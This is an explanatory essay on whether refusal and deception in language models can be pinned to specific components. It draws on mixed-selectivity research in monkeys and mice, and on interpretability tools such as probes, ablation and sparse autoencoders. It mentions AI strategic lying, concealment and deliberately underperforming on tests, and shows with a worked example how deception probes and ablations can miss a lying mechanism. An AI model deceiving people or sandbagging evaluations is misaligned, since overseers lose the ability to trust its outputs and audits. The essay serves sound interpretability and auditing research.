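# Whether safety-relevant computation can be localized when components serve many functions

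## What it means to say that a function sits in one part of a network

Localization of function is the idea that a particular part of a system does a particular job. Neurologists have argued about it for brains since the nineteenth century, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability now argue about it for language models. These researchers examine the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. Developers choose the training process, and the roles of the parts emerge from it rather than from a design.

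An auditor checking a language model before its release might want to find the parts that make it refuse dangerous requests or deceive people, then inspect or alter only those parts. This plan requires the model to have parts that correspond to those jobs, and brains give some reason to doubt that it does. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that supports flexible behavior, often respond to combinations of the things an experimenter varies, so no simple label fits such a cell. If language models handle refusal and deception in a similar way, an auditor who goes through the parts one by one could examine the relevant ones without recognizing them.

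### The parts of a transformer and the tools for examining them

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it.

A layer has two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information from some token positions to others. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, through thousands of neurons. A neuron in a model is a simple thing. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, the neuron adds its activation, a single number, times one fixed vector to the residual stream. So an MLP block with *n* neurons changes the residual stream *h* like this:

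$h_{new} = h + a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_n w_n$

The activations $a_i$ depend on the text, but the vectors $w_i$ are fixed after training. A neuron can therefore add more or less to the residual stream, or add in the opposite direction if its activation is negative, but always along the same line.

Here, "component" means any part of a network that someone can inspect or alter on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a whole layer. A direction is a fixed pattern across many coordinates of an activation vector, and it may represent a concept. A thousand neurons can each contribute a little to one direction, so the same function can look concentrated when we count directions but spread out when we count neurons.

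Researchers have a few standard tools for connecting components to jobs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train to read some property from a model's activations, for example whether a statement in the prompt is true. Ablation means switching a component off, or replacing its output with a neutral value, to see what changes. Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different prompt. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a model that is completing "the capital of France is" while the researcher inserts activations from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer moves from Paris to Rome, the patched component carried something that distinguishes the two prompts. (The test is blind to whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.)

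A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They hope these features will be easier to label than neurons, but the rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, its text prediction dropped to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's training text. Autoencoders trained on general pretraining text usually have no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data do.

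All of these tools can find things that aren't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional scenes. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A claim to have found deception neurons is poorly supported until someone has tried the same method on a network that can't deceive.

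### Neurons that mix variables

Neuroscientists have a precise vocabulary for cells that respond to more than one thing. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, explain it with an animal that sees one of two stimuli in one of two contexts. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to one variable only. With linear mixed selectivity, its response is a weighted sum of its responses to the separate variables. With nonlinear mixed selectivity, no such sum fits. Some made-up firing rates, in spikes per second, show the difference:

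| Neuron | Stimulus A, context 1 | Stimulus B, context 1 | Stimulus A, context 2 | Stimulus B, context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 35 |

When the stimulus changes from A to B, the pure neuron fires 20 more spikes in either context, and the context itself has no effect on its firing. The linear mixed neuron also fires 20 more in either context, and context 2 adds 10 spikes whichever stimulus is shown. The nonlinear mixed neuron fires no additional spikes in context 1 but 30 more in context 2, so the effect of stimulus B on it depends on the context.

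The distinction also shows up in the geometry of a whole population. Give each neuron its own axis, and plot each of the four conditions as a point. The dimensionality of the population is the smallest number of axes needed to place all the points. If every neuron is pure or linear mixed, the four points lie in a flat plane, however many neurons there are. Add the nonlinear mixed neuron and they form a tetrahedron, which takes three dimensions. (Extra dimensions are useful to whatever reads the population, which is the main theoretical reason for expecting networks to mix.)

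Interpretability researchers call a model neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in an image classifier that responds to dog noses and metal poles. The paper also treats polysemanticity as the machine version of mixed selectivity. This is close but not quite right, because mixed selectivity is relative to the variables an experimenter chose to vary, while polysemanticity is relative to an observer's sense of which things belong together. A brain-imaging paper, *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category in the human brain*, gives the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron as a familiar example of nonlinear mixing, because it responds to the conjunction of female, actress and blonde-haired but to none of these alone. By the test in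 the table, that cell mixes three variables nonlinearly, yet it has about as clear a single job as a neuron could have. And a neuron that responds to dog noses and to metal poles, and simply adds the two responses when both appear, would be polysemantic without any nonlinear mixing. So evidence of nonlinear mixing in a language model wouldn't, on its own, show that the model's neurons lack single jobs.

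The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. Black and colleagues illustrate it with two neurons, one that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both fire, they push a later "car" neuron over its threshold, while the neurons for their other meanings stay below theirs. The network represents the car wheel in the two neurons jointly, not in either one alone. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its best-known examples, so the extent of superposition in real networks is disputed.

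### Four things that "localized" can mean

The claim that a model performs a function in a particular set of components can mean any of four things. The function may be decodable there, meaning that a researcher can read it from those components. The components may be necessary, so that the function fails without them. They may be sufficient to produce the function. Or they may be specific to it, meaning that they do nothing else.

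A part can have one of these properties without the others, in a car as well as in a network. The fuel level is decodable from the gauge, but the engine runs just as well with the gauge broken. A main fuse is necessary for the headlights but not specific to them, since pulling it also cuts power to the radio. The starter motor is sufficient to start the engine but not necessary, since rolling the car down a hill can also start it. A spark plug is specific to ignition but not sufficient for it, since it can't ignite fuel without the rest of the engine.

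A successful probe of a model is evidence only of decodability. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can train probes successfully on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Ablation tests necessity, but backup components sometimes take over, so the behavior can survive the loss of a part that normally produces it. Components are sufficient in a weak sense if activating them produces the behavior in an otherwise intact model, and in a strong sense if they reproduce the behavior with everything else ablated. Researchers who look for circuits (small subnetworks that carry out one task) test something like strong sufficiency, which they call faithfulness. They also check for minimality, meaning that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary, and completeness, meaning that nothing outside it matters to the task.

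None of those three checks tests specificity, which depends on what else the components do. Specificity is the claim that most often goes untested, and it has already caused trouble in neuroscience. Méloux and colleagues describe the problem of reverse inference, in which a researcher infers a mental process from activity in a brain region. The inference fails because a region can be involved in more than one process. An auditor makes the same inference when they see a "deception" component activate and conclude that the model is deceiving someone.

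What an auditor needs to show about a set of components depends on how the auditor plans to use them. To detect deception, the auditor only needs to show that it can be decoded from the components, provided the signal holds up on new cases. To disable deception, the auditor needs to show that the components are necessary for it, and to do so without damaging anything else, that they are also specific to it. Concluding that the model won't deceive after finding nothing in some components is harder than any of these, because the auditor has to know that no other components could produce deception.

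### One job per component, or few components per job

People often confuse the question of whether each component does one job with the question of whether only a few components do each job. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two corresponding ways of working. Some researchers start from a component and look for its role, while others start from a role and look for its components. All four combinations of answers to the two questions are possible, so answering yes to one doesn't settle the other.

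| | Few components do each job | Many components share each job |
|---|---|---|
| **Each component does one job** | One neuron detects requests for weapons and does nothing else | Hundreds of neurons each add one concept that bears on a fact, and the model recalls the fact from their sum |
| **Each component does several jobs** | One neuron detects both dog noses and metal poles, and no other neuron detects either | Each feature lies across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features |

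The auditor's plan assumes that the function sits in one component and that this component does nothing else. If the component also serves other functions, the auditor can find it but can't remove it without breaking them. In superposition, the function is spread across many components that each serve several functions, so inspecting neurons one at a time reveals little.

There is evidence that real models are often in the top right. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so each was readable even though the function was spread across many of them. An auditor in that position can understand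 every component involved and still have a long list of components to check.

Both questions also require a standard for what counts as one function. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in an open model from Meta that adds the name "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated functions if we count by what makes it fire, but only one if we count by what it contributes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept.

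"Few" is also poorly defined. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token for their predictions to stay almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. That measurement covers everything a model does on a token, not one job such as refusal. Still, a claim that larger models use fewer neurons needs to specify the share or the count, because the two move in opposite directions.

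### What counts as refusal and as deception

Refusal, as a working definition, is a reply that declines a request the model is able to carry out. This includes declining to explain how to build a bomb and declining a harmless request out of excessive caution. Refusal is convenient to study because a reader can usually recognize it from the reply alone. But it involves more than one step. The model has to detect that a request is harmful, and something has to turn that into a reply that declines. A component could be necessary for one of these steps and irrelevant to the other.

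Deception is a looser category. A working definition is output that tends to give someone a false belief when the model itself represents the truth. Without the second condition, any error that misled someone would count as deception, but no one can check that condition from the output alone. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list the formal definition of "lying" and "deception" in an AI system among the questions researchers still have to answer. They observe that interpretability work has mostly studied how networks implement behaviors, and much less what function a behavior like deception serves.

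"Deception" can refer to at least three different things. In instructed lying, the prompt tells the model to give false answers. Researchers can produce thousands of examples of this, so it is tempting to use them to train probes. In strategic lying, the model makes false statements that nobody asked for and that serve some goal. He and colleagues mention a model that gave a human worker false information to complete its task. In concealment, the model leaves something out or deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, and it may not make any false statements.

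These may not share any components. A probe trained on instructed lies might have learned only to detect an instruction to lie, in which case it would not help with the other two.

A component may also respond to deception without helping to produce it. Anthropic's researchers found features related to lying in their model Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned in their 2024 account in the Transformer Circuits Thread that containing information about lies is different from lying. Sharkey and colleagues expect the two to be hard to tell apart, but think a method that flags both can still help catch actual lying. That is reasonable for an alarm, but not enough for an auditor who wants to delete the mechanism that produces deception, since deleting a component that only recognizes deception would leave the deception in place and might make the model worse at detecting other people's lies.

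## What recordings from the brain show about neurons that mix variables

The best-known evidence for nonlinear mixing comes from two monkeys that had to remember which objects they had seen, and in what order. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analyzed recordings of 237 neurons from the monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, trace the term "mixed selectivity" to the 2013 paper. Other researchers have since looked for nonlinear mixing in other tasks, animals and brain regions, and some found much less of it.

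### Monkeys remembering two objects

On each trial the monkey saw one object, waited, saw a second object, and waited again. It then took one of two tests. In recognition blocks the monkey saw another sequence of two objects and had to release a bar if this sequence matched the first one. In recall blocks it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the order they had appeared. The first object came from a set of four and the second from the remaining three, so with two kinds of test there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

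Many of the neurons were hard to label. One responded to a particular object, C, when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only after object C. Recordings of the second neuron from recognition blocks alone would have given little reason to think it responded to objects.

Rigotti and colleagues wanted to know how much information sits in these mixtures, so they removed from the data the thing that a traditional analysis looks for. Traditionally, a neuron counts as selective for the kind of test if its average firing rate in recall blocks differs from its average in recognition blocks. The authors added noise to each neuron's responses so that the two averages became equal, but kept the differences between individual conditions. A made-up neuron, with only three objects, shows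 what is left:

| Kind of test | Object A | Object B | Object C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Recognition | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Guessing "recall" whenever this neuron fires fewer than 15 spikes per second gives the right answer in five of the six conditions, even though by the traditional standard the neuron carries no information about the kind of test. A readout that combines hundreds of neurons, each with its own odd pattern, can use much more information.

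The real data showed much the same pattern. Before the removal, a linear decoder could identify the kind of test and both objects with peak accuracy close to 100%. After the removal, it could still identify all three better than chance, though accuracy for the kind of test started at chance and climbed toward its original level during the trial. This makes sense because the monkey had seen no objects early in the trial, so the neurons had no object information to mix with the kind of test.

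Suppose an auditor searches a model for neurons whose average activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. If the model represents harmfulness the way these monkeys' neurons represented the kind of test after the removal, the auditor will find none, even though a linear probe on the whole population would distinguish the two kinds of request.

### Counting dimensions

The authors also wanted to measure the dimensionality of the population, which is difficult in noisy recordings. They got at it indirectly, by counting how many yes-or-no classifications a linear readout can make. A linear readout multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the sum is above a threshold. With 24 conditions there are $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) ways to assign a yes or a no to each one. If $N_c$ is the number of these that the readout can implement, as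 judged on trials it wasn't trained on, the estimated dimensionality is

$d = \log_2 N_c$

Each extra dimension therefore doubles the number of possible classifications, and the most that 24 conditions allow is $d = 24$. (Geometrically, 24 points need at most 23 axes. The count comes out one higher because the readout can also adjust its threshold.)

During the delay after the second object, the estimated number of dimensions rose with the number of neurons included and leveled off near the maximum of 24. The same analysis of simulated neurons that each encoded one variable, with the same amount of noise, gave fewer than 8 dimensions. By the formula, that is fewer than 256 of the 16.8 million possible classifications.

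The figure of 24 depends partly on artificial neurons. To study populations larger than 237, the researchers created new neurons by shuffling the object labels on the recorded ones, so that a cell's responses to A, B, C and D became responses to B, D, A and C. They checked that this didn't create dimensions artificially, but the upper end of the curve still describes what a larger population would do if its cells resembled the recorded ones.

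High dimensionality also doesn't imply that the neurons are hard to label. A population made up of 24 groups of neurons, each responding in exactly one condition, would also reach 24 dimensions, and an experimenter could label every cell correctly. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out for their data. Their neurons tended to respond in many conditions, and the most selective cells contributed little to the dimensionality. But knowing only a network's dimensionality isn't enough to tell these two cases apart.

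### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

If nonlinear mixing helps the animal do the task, there should be less of it when the animal gets the task wrong. Rigotti and colleagues tested this on recall trials because the monkeys made too few errors in recognition. They had enough error trials to analyze 121 neurons. With 12 recall conditions, the dimensionality of these neurons' activity could be at most 12. It was close to that maximum on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials.

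The monkeys had apparently not forgotten the objects, since a decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials. The researchers then split each neuron's response into a part that a weighted sum could explain and a nonlinear remainder. The difference between correct and error trials persisted when they removed the weighted-sum part but almost disappeared when they removed the remainder, so the drop came from the nonlinear part of the mixing.

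This is the most striking result in the paper, and the one that later recordings have had the most trouble reproducing.

### Recordings that found less mixing

The monkeys in the 2013 analysis were already trained, so it couldn't show whether they had the mixed neurons before they learned the task. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues compared recordings from before and after monkeys learned working memory tasks (*Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, 2020; published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2021). Nonlinear mixing emerged with training, but only a modest share of neurons had it, and in some versions of the task almost none did. When the monkeys had to remember shapes as well as locations, their neurons did not mix shape with the other variables any more than before. The amount of mixing did not predict how well the monkeys performed.

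The same laboratory then recorded more neurons during a different task. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) recorded 404 prefrontal neurons and 654 neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region toward the back of the head that is active in many of the same tasks. Two monkeys saw a white square, waited three seconds, and saw a second square. They had to keep looking at the center of the screen if the second square was in the same place as the first, and look at the second square if it was somewhere else. A neuron counted as nonlinear if its preference among locations depended on whether the square came first or second.

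Only 8.7% of prefrontal neurons and 4.4% of parietal neurons met this criterion. The statistical test had a 5% threshold, so it should flag about one neuron in twenty even if none mix variables. The parietal figure is therefore no higher than expected by chance, and the prefrontal figure is only a few percentage points above that. The researchers also looked for neurons that mixed location with whether the monkey had received a reward, and found about as many as they expected from false positives.

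Mixing increased over a session in both regions, and more so in the prefrontal cortex, as the monkeys learned where the squares were likely to appear. But it was about the same on error trials as on correct ones. The average score for nonlinear mixing in prefrontal neurons was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors. Dang and colleagues caution that they had fewer error trials than correct ones, and that with so little mixing to begin with, a further drop might have been too small to detect.

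The two groups may have got such different results partly because of the task. The 2013 experiment varied three things at once, while the 2022 analysis looked at two at a time. The groups also used different measures.

Dang and colleagues counted neurons that individually passed a test for mixing variables, whereas Rigotti and colleagues analyzed the whole population together. A thousand neurons could each mix variables too weakly to pass the individual test and still add up to many dimensions. A low percentage of mixed neurons is therefore compatible with high dimensionality, though the two papers do conflict on errors.

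Dimensionality also changes with practice. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in two macaques, starting from the first session of a new task. The animals saw a color and then a shape, and only the combination predicted whether a reward would follow. As they learned this single task, the dimensionality of their prefrontal activity fell. This fits poorly with any simple account in which prefrontal neurons mix variables as much as they can, since the rule itself required combining color and shape nonlinearly.

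### Mixing outside the prefrontal cortex

Mice also have mixed neurons, including in brain areas where a textbook might not suggest looking for them. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), Kira, Safaai and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls of the stem were black or white at first, and then the color disappeared for about a second. At the end of the stem, one arm turned black and the other white, and the mouse got a reward for turning toward the arm that matched the earlier wall color. The same view of the two arms could require a left turn on one trial and a right turn on the next, so the mouse had to combine memory with sight. After two to four months of training, the mice chose correctly about 90% of the time.

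The researchers imaged thousands of neurons across the back of the cortex. Some responded to the remembered color and some to the arrangement of the arms. Others were active mostly for one of the four combinations, such as when the mouse remembered black and the white arm was on the left. These cells became active early enough to influence the turn. On a nonlinearity scale from 0 (a plain sum) to 1, mixed cells averaged 0.56, compared with about 0.20 for data with shuffled trial labels.

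Mixed cells were common, but so were cells selective for a single variable. In one comparison, 640 cells were mixed, 350 were selective only for the remembered color, and 568 were selective only for the arms. The mixed cells were densest in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, and some were in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes.

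Learning mattered here as well. A comparison with mice that ran the same maze but got a reward just for reaching the junction showed that training had produced the mixed code. Unlike Dang and colleagues' study, this one found a link with errors. Before a wrong turn, the neurons carried less information about which arm held the reward. Forgetting can't fully explain this, because the difference remained between correct and wrong trials on which the neurons represented the remembered color about equally well.

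### Whether mixed neurons fall into groups

If mixed neurons came in a few recognizable types, an auditor could label the types instead of every cell. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of mixing. In categorical mixing, neurons fall into groups with similar response profiles, while in category-free mixing, the proportions in which variables are mixed vary from cell to cell, with no gaps separating groups.

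Early studies reached different conclusions about different brain regions. In 2014 Raposo and colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex of rats that judged how fast a series of flashes or clicks was, then chose one of two ports. As Vaccari and colleagues describe the results, most neurons encoded some mixture of the choice and the type of stimulus, and neurons rarely encoded only one, yet a linear classifier could easily decode the task from the population. In 2019 Hirokawa and colleagues reported that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats did fall into groups tied to variables such as confidence and reward. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a packed and heated workshop on whether neurons specialize, held at a 2023 neuroscience conference, where supporters of specialization cited the 2019 paper.

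Some cases fall in between. Vaccari and colleagues summarize recordings from a person with tetraplegia who imagined or attempted moving the left or right hand or shoulder. Different groups of parietal neurons represented the two body parts. Within each group, though, neurons randomly mixed information about the side of the body and whether the movement was imagined or attempted. A search for distinct groups of neurons would therefore have found one for the hand but not one for the left side.

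These papers used different animals, brain regions and tasks, and any of these differences could explain why they disagreed. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, removed most of that variation by analyzing 43 cortical regions in mice that all performed the same task. The mice turned a wheel to bring an image to the center of a screen, and the International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium, had recorded about 14,000 of their neurons. Posani and colleagues estimated how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables, such as which side the image appeared on, the mouse's choice, and the movement of its whiskers. Each neuron thus became a point in a space with eight axes, where specialized types of neurons would form separate clumps.

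A clustering algorithm will divide almost any cloud of points into clumps, whether or not they are real. So the authors generated artificial neurons from a single smooth cloud with the same average, spread and correlations as the real data, and ran the algorithm on those too. Some apparent groups showed up in both. They accepted a region as categorical only if its clumps were significantly tighter than the artificial ones. (The idea came from earlier work on the orbitofrontal cortex that had found categories, so the method is not biased against them in any obvious way.)

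Only three regions passed: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area, and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Clustering got weaker and dimensionality got higher from the sensory regions toward the ones associated with cognition. But pooling neurons from across the cortex made groups reappear, because different regions specialize in different variables. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to a map of voters, where whole areas lean one way but each contains a mix of opinions.

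The paper, published in *Nature* in July 2026, is the best evidence so far against neat categories of neurons within a brain region. However, the model behind the eight numbers explained on average only 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity, and neurons that showed no clumps in eight variables might still separate along a ninth. All the data came from one fairly simple task. Stefano Fusi, a senior author of the paper, told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

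Conversely, a neuron may look specialized only because the experiment varied too few things, as Vaccari and colleagues point out. They add that researchers may call a neuron selective if it encodes a position, which combines two coordinates, but mixed if it encodes a position and a context. So, as with polysemantic neurons, the label depends on what researchers count as one thing. An auditor of a language model can also vary too few things by testing too narrow a set of prompts.

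### Which neurons the behavior depends on

Rigotti and colleagues removed the neurons' selectivity only in the recorded data, years after the monkeys had finished the task. Successful decoding from that data established that information about each variable was spread across the population. But, as with a probe on a language model, it didn't establish that anything downstream used the information.

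The error trials are a good reason to take seriously the idea that nonlinear mixing is important for correct behavior. The identities of both objects could be fully decoded even when the monkeys failed, so the presence of that information was not enough for success. Dimensionality did drop when the monkeys failed, but something else, such as a lapse of attention, could have separately caused both the drop and the mistake. The paper presents the importance of nonlinear mixing as a hypothesis.

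Identifying causes requires interfering with the neurons. Kira and colleagues did some of this by silencing cells in mouse cortex, using laser light through the skull to activate nearby inhibitory neurons. The mice made the most mistakes when the light hit visual, parietal or retrosplenial cortex, and far fewer when it hit motor areas, so they needed the three posterior regions. But mixed cells were sparsest in parietal cortex, so a map of mixed cells would have been a poor guide to where interference would do damage.

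The light also silenced all the cells within about a millimeter, both mixed and specialized. To find out whether the mice relied on the mixed cells in particular, researchers would have to silence only those. That is very hard to do in a mouse, but in a language model a researcher can ablate any chosen group of neurons.

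## What theory says mixing gains and costs

Before ablating the mixed neurons in a language model, it helps to work out what the model should lose. A very small example is enough to do this.

Suppose a model reads a statement and answers "true" or "false". Let $S$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Let $C$ be 1 if the prompt tells the model to lie and 0 otherwise. The model should answer "true" when exactly one of $S$ and $C$ is 1, which happens when the statement is true and there is no instruction to lie, or when the statement is false and there is one. This function is called exclusive-or.

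### Exclusive-or with three neurons

| Situation | $r_1 = S$ | $r_2 = C$ | $r_3 = S \times C$ | Correct answer | $r_1 + r_2 - 2r_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, no instruction to lie | 0 | 0 | 0 | "false" | 0 |
| True statement, no instruction to lie | 1 | 0 | 0 | "true" | 1 |
| False statement, told to lie | 0 | 1 | 0 | "true" | 1 |
| True statement, told to lie | 1 | 1 | 1 | "false" | 0 |

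A linear readout that has only $r_1$ and $r_2$ can't do this. Suppose it outputs "true" when $a r_1 + b r_2 > t$, for some weights $a$ and $b$ and threshold $t$. It must output "true" when only $S$ is 1, so $a > t$, and when only $C$ is 1, so $b > t$. Adding these gives $a + b > 2t$. It must output "false" when both are 0, so $t \ge 0$, and therefore $a + b > t$. But then it also outputs "true" when both are 1, which is wrong.

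The neuron $r_3$, which is active only when $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both 1, solves the problem. The sum $r_1 + r_2 - 2r_3$ is 1 in the two cases where the answer should be "true" and 0 in the other two, so any threshold between 0 and 1 separates them.

On a plot of $r_1$ against $r_2$, the four situations are the corners of a square. The two corners where the answer is "true" are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The mixed neuron adds a third coordinate, which is 0 for three of the corners, at (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and 1 for the fourth, at (1,1,1). The four points then form a tetrahedron, so a plane can separate any one or two of them from the rest.

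Ablating $r_3$ drops the lifted corner back into the plane, and the readout then computes $r_1 + r_2$, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four situations. Only the last answer changes. When told to lie about a true statement, the model now answers "true", but it still lies about false statements. An auditor who tested the ablated model only on true statements would conclude that it could no longer lie. Probes for $S$ or $C$ would not detect the damage, because both are still perfectly decodable.

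The label an auditor would give this neuron is also somewhat arbitrary. Since $r_3$ is active only when the model is about to deny a true statement, it looks like a lying neuron. But the network could do the same task if $r_3$ instead computed $S \times (1 - C)$ and the output were $r_2 - r_1 + 2r_3$. Then $r_3$ would be active only when the statement is true and there is no instruction to lie, so it would look like an honesty neuron. Ablating it would make the model deny true statements even without an instruction to lie.

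### More readouts from the same population

Tye and colleagues use the same construction, with $1 - S \times C$ as the mixed neuron, to explain why brains mix variables. Their example is a mouse that smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and should then eat only the matching fruit.

The gain from mixing grows quickly with the number of variables. With two variables, there are 16 possible yes-or-no functions of the four situations, and a linear readout of $r_1$ and $r_2$ fails only on exclusive-or and its opposite. With three two-valued variables, a linear readout of pure neurons can compute 104 of 256 functions. With four, it can compute 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%. With enough different mixed neurons, a linear readout can compute every function, so an animal can learn a new task by changing only the readout.

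The mixed neurons must differ from one another to add more dimensions, since a hundred copies of $r_3$ add no more than one copy does. Linear mixing adds no dimensions. Tye and colleagues note that if firing rates can't be negative, pure neurons support a linear readout equally well while using less energy.

I don't think theory alone can settle how much of this flexibility a language model needs. A network that learns one task may need only a few specific mixtures, such as $r_3$. Tye and colleagues expect diverse, high-dimensional mixing when neurons get little information about the task they support, or when an animal has to switch between many tasks. Language models learn by backpropagation, which computes a separate correction for every weight, so their neurons get plenty of information about the task. That suggests they need less of this mixing. But they also have to handle an enormous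 number of different tasks, which suggests they need more.

A transformer can also keep $S$ and $C$ separate through most of its layers and combine them just before it answers. The argument implies that some component mixes them nonlinearly, but it doesn't determine where that component is.

### Reliable signals from noisy neurons

Neurons are noisy, so the same stimulus can produce a different number of spikes each time. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, asked whether mixing protects signals from this noise. In their model, a stimulus has $K$ features, each with $n$ possible values, and each neuron in a code of order $O$ responds to one combination of values for $O$ of the features.

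Suppose the features are shape (square or triangle) and color (red or blue). The order-1 code has four pure neurons, one each for square, triangle, red and blue, and a red square activates two of them. The order-2 code also has four neurons, but each responds to one combination, so a red square activates only one.

If the red square turns blue, one neuron switches off and another switches on in either code, so the patterns for the two squares are equally far apart. But the mixed code used only half the energy. If it spends as much as the pure code, its active neuron can fire more strongly, and the squared distance between the patterns doubles. In general, if $\Delta$ is the distance between the two most similar patterns and $P$ is the energy that each pattern costs,

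$\Delta^2 / P = 2O / K$

so more mixing always buys more distance for the same energy. This matters because noise causes an error when it pushes a pattern more than halfway to a neighboring one, and large pushes are much rarer than small ones. With three features of five values each and a signal-to-noise ratio of 9, the paper's approximation gives about one error in 700 for the pure code and one in 80 million for the fully mixed code.

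Mixing requires more neurons. In that example, the pure code needs 15 and the fully mixed code needs 125. With six features of ten values each, they need 60 and one million. When the fully mixed code makes an error, the error also tends to be larger, because its patterns are all equally far apart. It is as likely to confuse a line at 90° with one at 180° as with one at 100°. When energy is scarce, a purer code can therefore have a smaller average error even though it makes more errors.

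The effect of mixing also depends on where the noise enters. Johnston and colleagues mostly added noise after the mixing, but when they added it to the inputs, some kinds of noise raised the error rate of the more mixed codes. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) reports a similar weakness in a simulated network. As the researchers made the network's input noisier, the neurons that responded to the most complex combinations disappeared fastest, and the network's performance fell too.

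Reliability is a weaker reason to expect mixing in a language model, because its neurons don't misfire at random or use energy to spike. The size of the gain also doesn't depend on whether the neurons are easy to label. Neurons in the fully mixed code are easy to label, but Johnston and colleagues point out that the code can be rotated so that each stimulus activates almost every neuron to some degree, without changing the distances between the responses to different stimuli.

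### Why mixing makes generalization harder

An auditor usually trains a probe on one set of prompts and wants to use it on others, but mixing can stop the probe from working there. In the exclusive-or example, the mixed neuron could have an adjustable strength $g$, so that $r_3 = g \times S \times C$, and an auditor could train a probe on only true statements to detect the instruction to lie.

The probe is trained on two patterns, (1,0,0) without the instruction and (1,1,$g$) with it. The simplest probe measures activity along the difference between them, (0,1,$g$), and its threshold is halfway between their scores, at $(1 + g^2)/2$. On false statements, the pattern is (0,0,0) without the instruction, which scores 0, and (0,1,0) with it, which scores 1. The probe detects the instruction there only if 1 is above the threshold, which requires $g < 1$.

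If $g = 2$, the threshold is 2.5 and the probe misses every instruction to lie about a false statement, despite being perfect on true ones. If $g = 0$, the probe generalizes perfectly, but no linear readout can compute exclusive-or. There is a compromise at $g = 0.5$, where the probe generalizes and $r_1 + r_2 - 4r_3$ computes exclusive-or. (The larger weight on $r_3$ would also amplify any noise in it.)

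Mixing involves a trade-off between discrimination and generalization. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes the two extremes as random mixed selectivity, which distinguishes situations well but generalizes poorly, and minimal selectivity, which does the opposite.

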